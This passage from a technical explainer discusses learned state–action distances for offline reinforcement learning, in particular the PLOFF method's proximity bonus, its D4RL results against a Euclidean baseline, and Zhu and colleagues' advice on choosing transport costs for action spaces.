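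The formula implies exceptions to the invariance that Dadashi and colleagues do not discuss. A nonlinear code changes which movements a uniform draw favours, just as it changes how InAC spreads its actions. Duplicate codes also make some actions more likely to be drawn.

Switching from absolute to relative joint commands doesn't change Euclidean distances within a state, but it can change d, because the formula applies the same action code in two different states. If the elbow is at 10° in one next state and at 30° in the other, the absolute command "20°" moves it to the same angle in both, whereas the relative command "+10°" leaves the two angles 20° apart.

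Since d is a sum of reward differences, it still depends on a choice of units, now that of the rewards. But rescaling the rewards also rescales Q, so a penalty equal to d would at least scale along with Q.

The distance also bounds differences in value, but only for a policy that acts at random. Two actions look alike if a random policy rarely reaches a distant goal from either of the states they lead to, even if a skilled policy could reach it from one of them. The older bisimulation metrics, which Zhu and colleagues describe, compare states. They take the maximum over actions instead of the average, and they bound differences in the best achievable value. Dadashi and colleagues preferred the average because a maximum can be too pessimistic and is hard to estimate when actions are continuous.

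### Does a learned distance improve results?

Dadashi and colleagues turned the distance into an offline algorithm, PLOFF:

1. A network maps each state–action pair to a vector, and the Euclidean distance between two vectors stands for d. A second network does the same for states, using 256 random actions to estimate the average in the formula.
2. For a proposed action in a given state, the program finds the closest logged state–action pair. To save time, it searches only among logged examples from similar states, which it has listed in advance.
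3. It adds a bonus proportional to Q(s, a) exp(−κd) to the policy's objective and to the target for Q, where d is now the distance to that closest pair and κ sets how fast the bonus fades. Rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, which should keep Q positive. With a negative Q, the bonus would favour actions far from the data.

A version that uses the plain Euclidean distance between states and actions tests the choice of metric. Both versions had the same hyperparameter search and ran with ten seeds. The table gives average D4RL scores over twelve locomotion and twelve simulated-hand datasets.

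| Tasks | No bonus | Euclidean distance | Learned distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 7.3 | 47.0 | 48.0 |
| Hand | −0.6 | 43.2 | 45.0 |

Staying near the data matters a great deal here, but the choice of distance makes very little difference. The learned distance leads on the hand tasks because of a single dataset of expert demonstrations of moving a ball, where it scores 107.0 against 77.3 for the Euclidean version. On the other eleven datasets, the Euclidean version is slightly ahead on average. Dadashi and colleagues are not surprised, since Euclidean distance already works well on some continuous control tasks. They expect a learned distance to matter more for complex tasks such as control from camera images. The actions also had a sensible encoding, as in the earlier comparisons, so this was not a hard test of the Euclidean version.

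A learned distance is guaranteed to converge from samples only if there is data on every pair of state–action pairs, but an offline dataset has no outcomes for the unfamiliar actions that the constraint is meant to restrict. The network has to extrapolate their distances from inputs that include the raw action codes. Adding noise to logged actions did increase the learned distance, as it should, but this does not show that the distances are accurate far from the data.

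In theory, the method fails when outcomes are random. If an action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, the rewards from two independent samples differ by 0.5 on average, so the action has a positive distance from itself. Dadashi and colleagues tested the method only in deterministic simulators.

Sparse rewards are a more common obstacle. In a small maze with one rewarded square, the learned distance tended to merge states far from the reward. One could compare next states directly instead of relying on differences in reward, but that requires a distance on states. Defining one means choosing how many centimetres of position equal one centimetre per second of velocity, so the distance again depends on the encoding, this time of states rather than actions.

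### Choosing a cost in practice

Zhu and colleagues advise putting as much effort into the ground cost as into the method for computing transport. They recommend normalising quantities with different units before combining them, and fixing the scale of the cost before setting any entropy term. For actions, they think the cost should usually reflect what the task requires, including which directions matter most, rather than default to Euclidean distance. They suggest starting with a W1 penalty as the offline constraint, using a metric suited to the action space, and warn that too strong a penalty makes the policy just clone β.

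Learned features can provide a better geometry than raw measurements, as token embeddings may do for words. But Zhu and colleagues caution that badly chosen features distort the metric and lower performance, and that even a frozen representation can become less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. If the distance reflects nothing relevant to the task, optimal transport mostly adds computation. They note that online methods that limit KL or density ratios often work well where actions have no meaningful geometry.

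How much a good cost function helps is still uncertain. Zhu and colleagues point to results from 2026 in which simple measures of proximity assigned rewards from demonstrations as well as optimal transport did. They call for experiments that separate the effect of the representation from that of the transport plan. For behaviour constraints, PLOFF's Euclidean comparison is a small step in that direction, because it changes only the distance.
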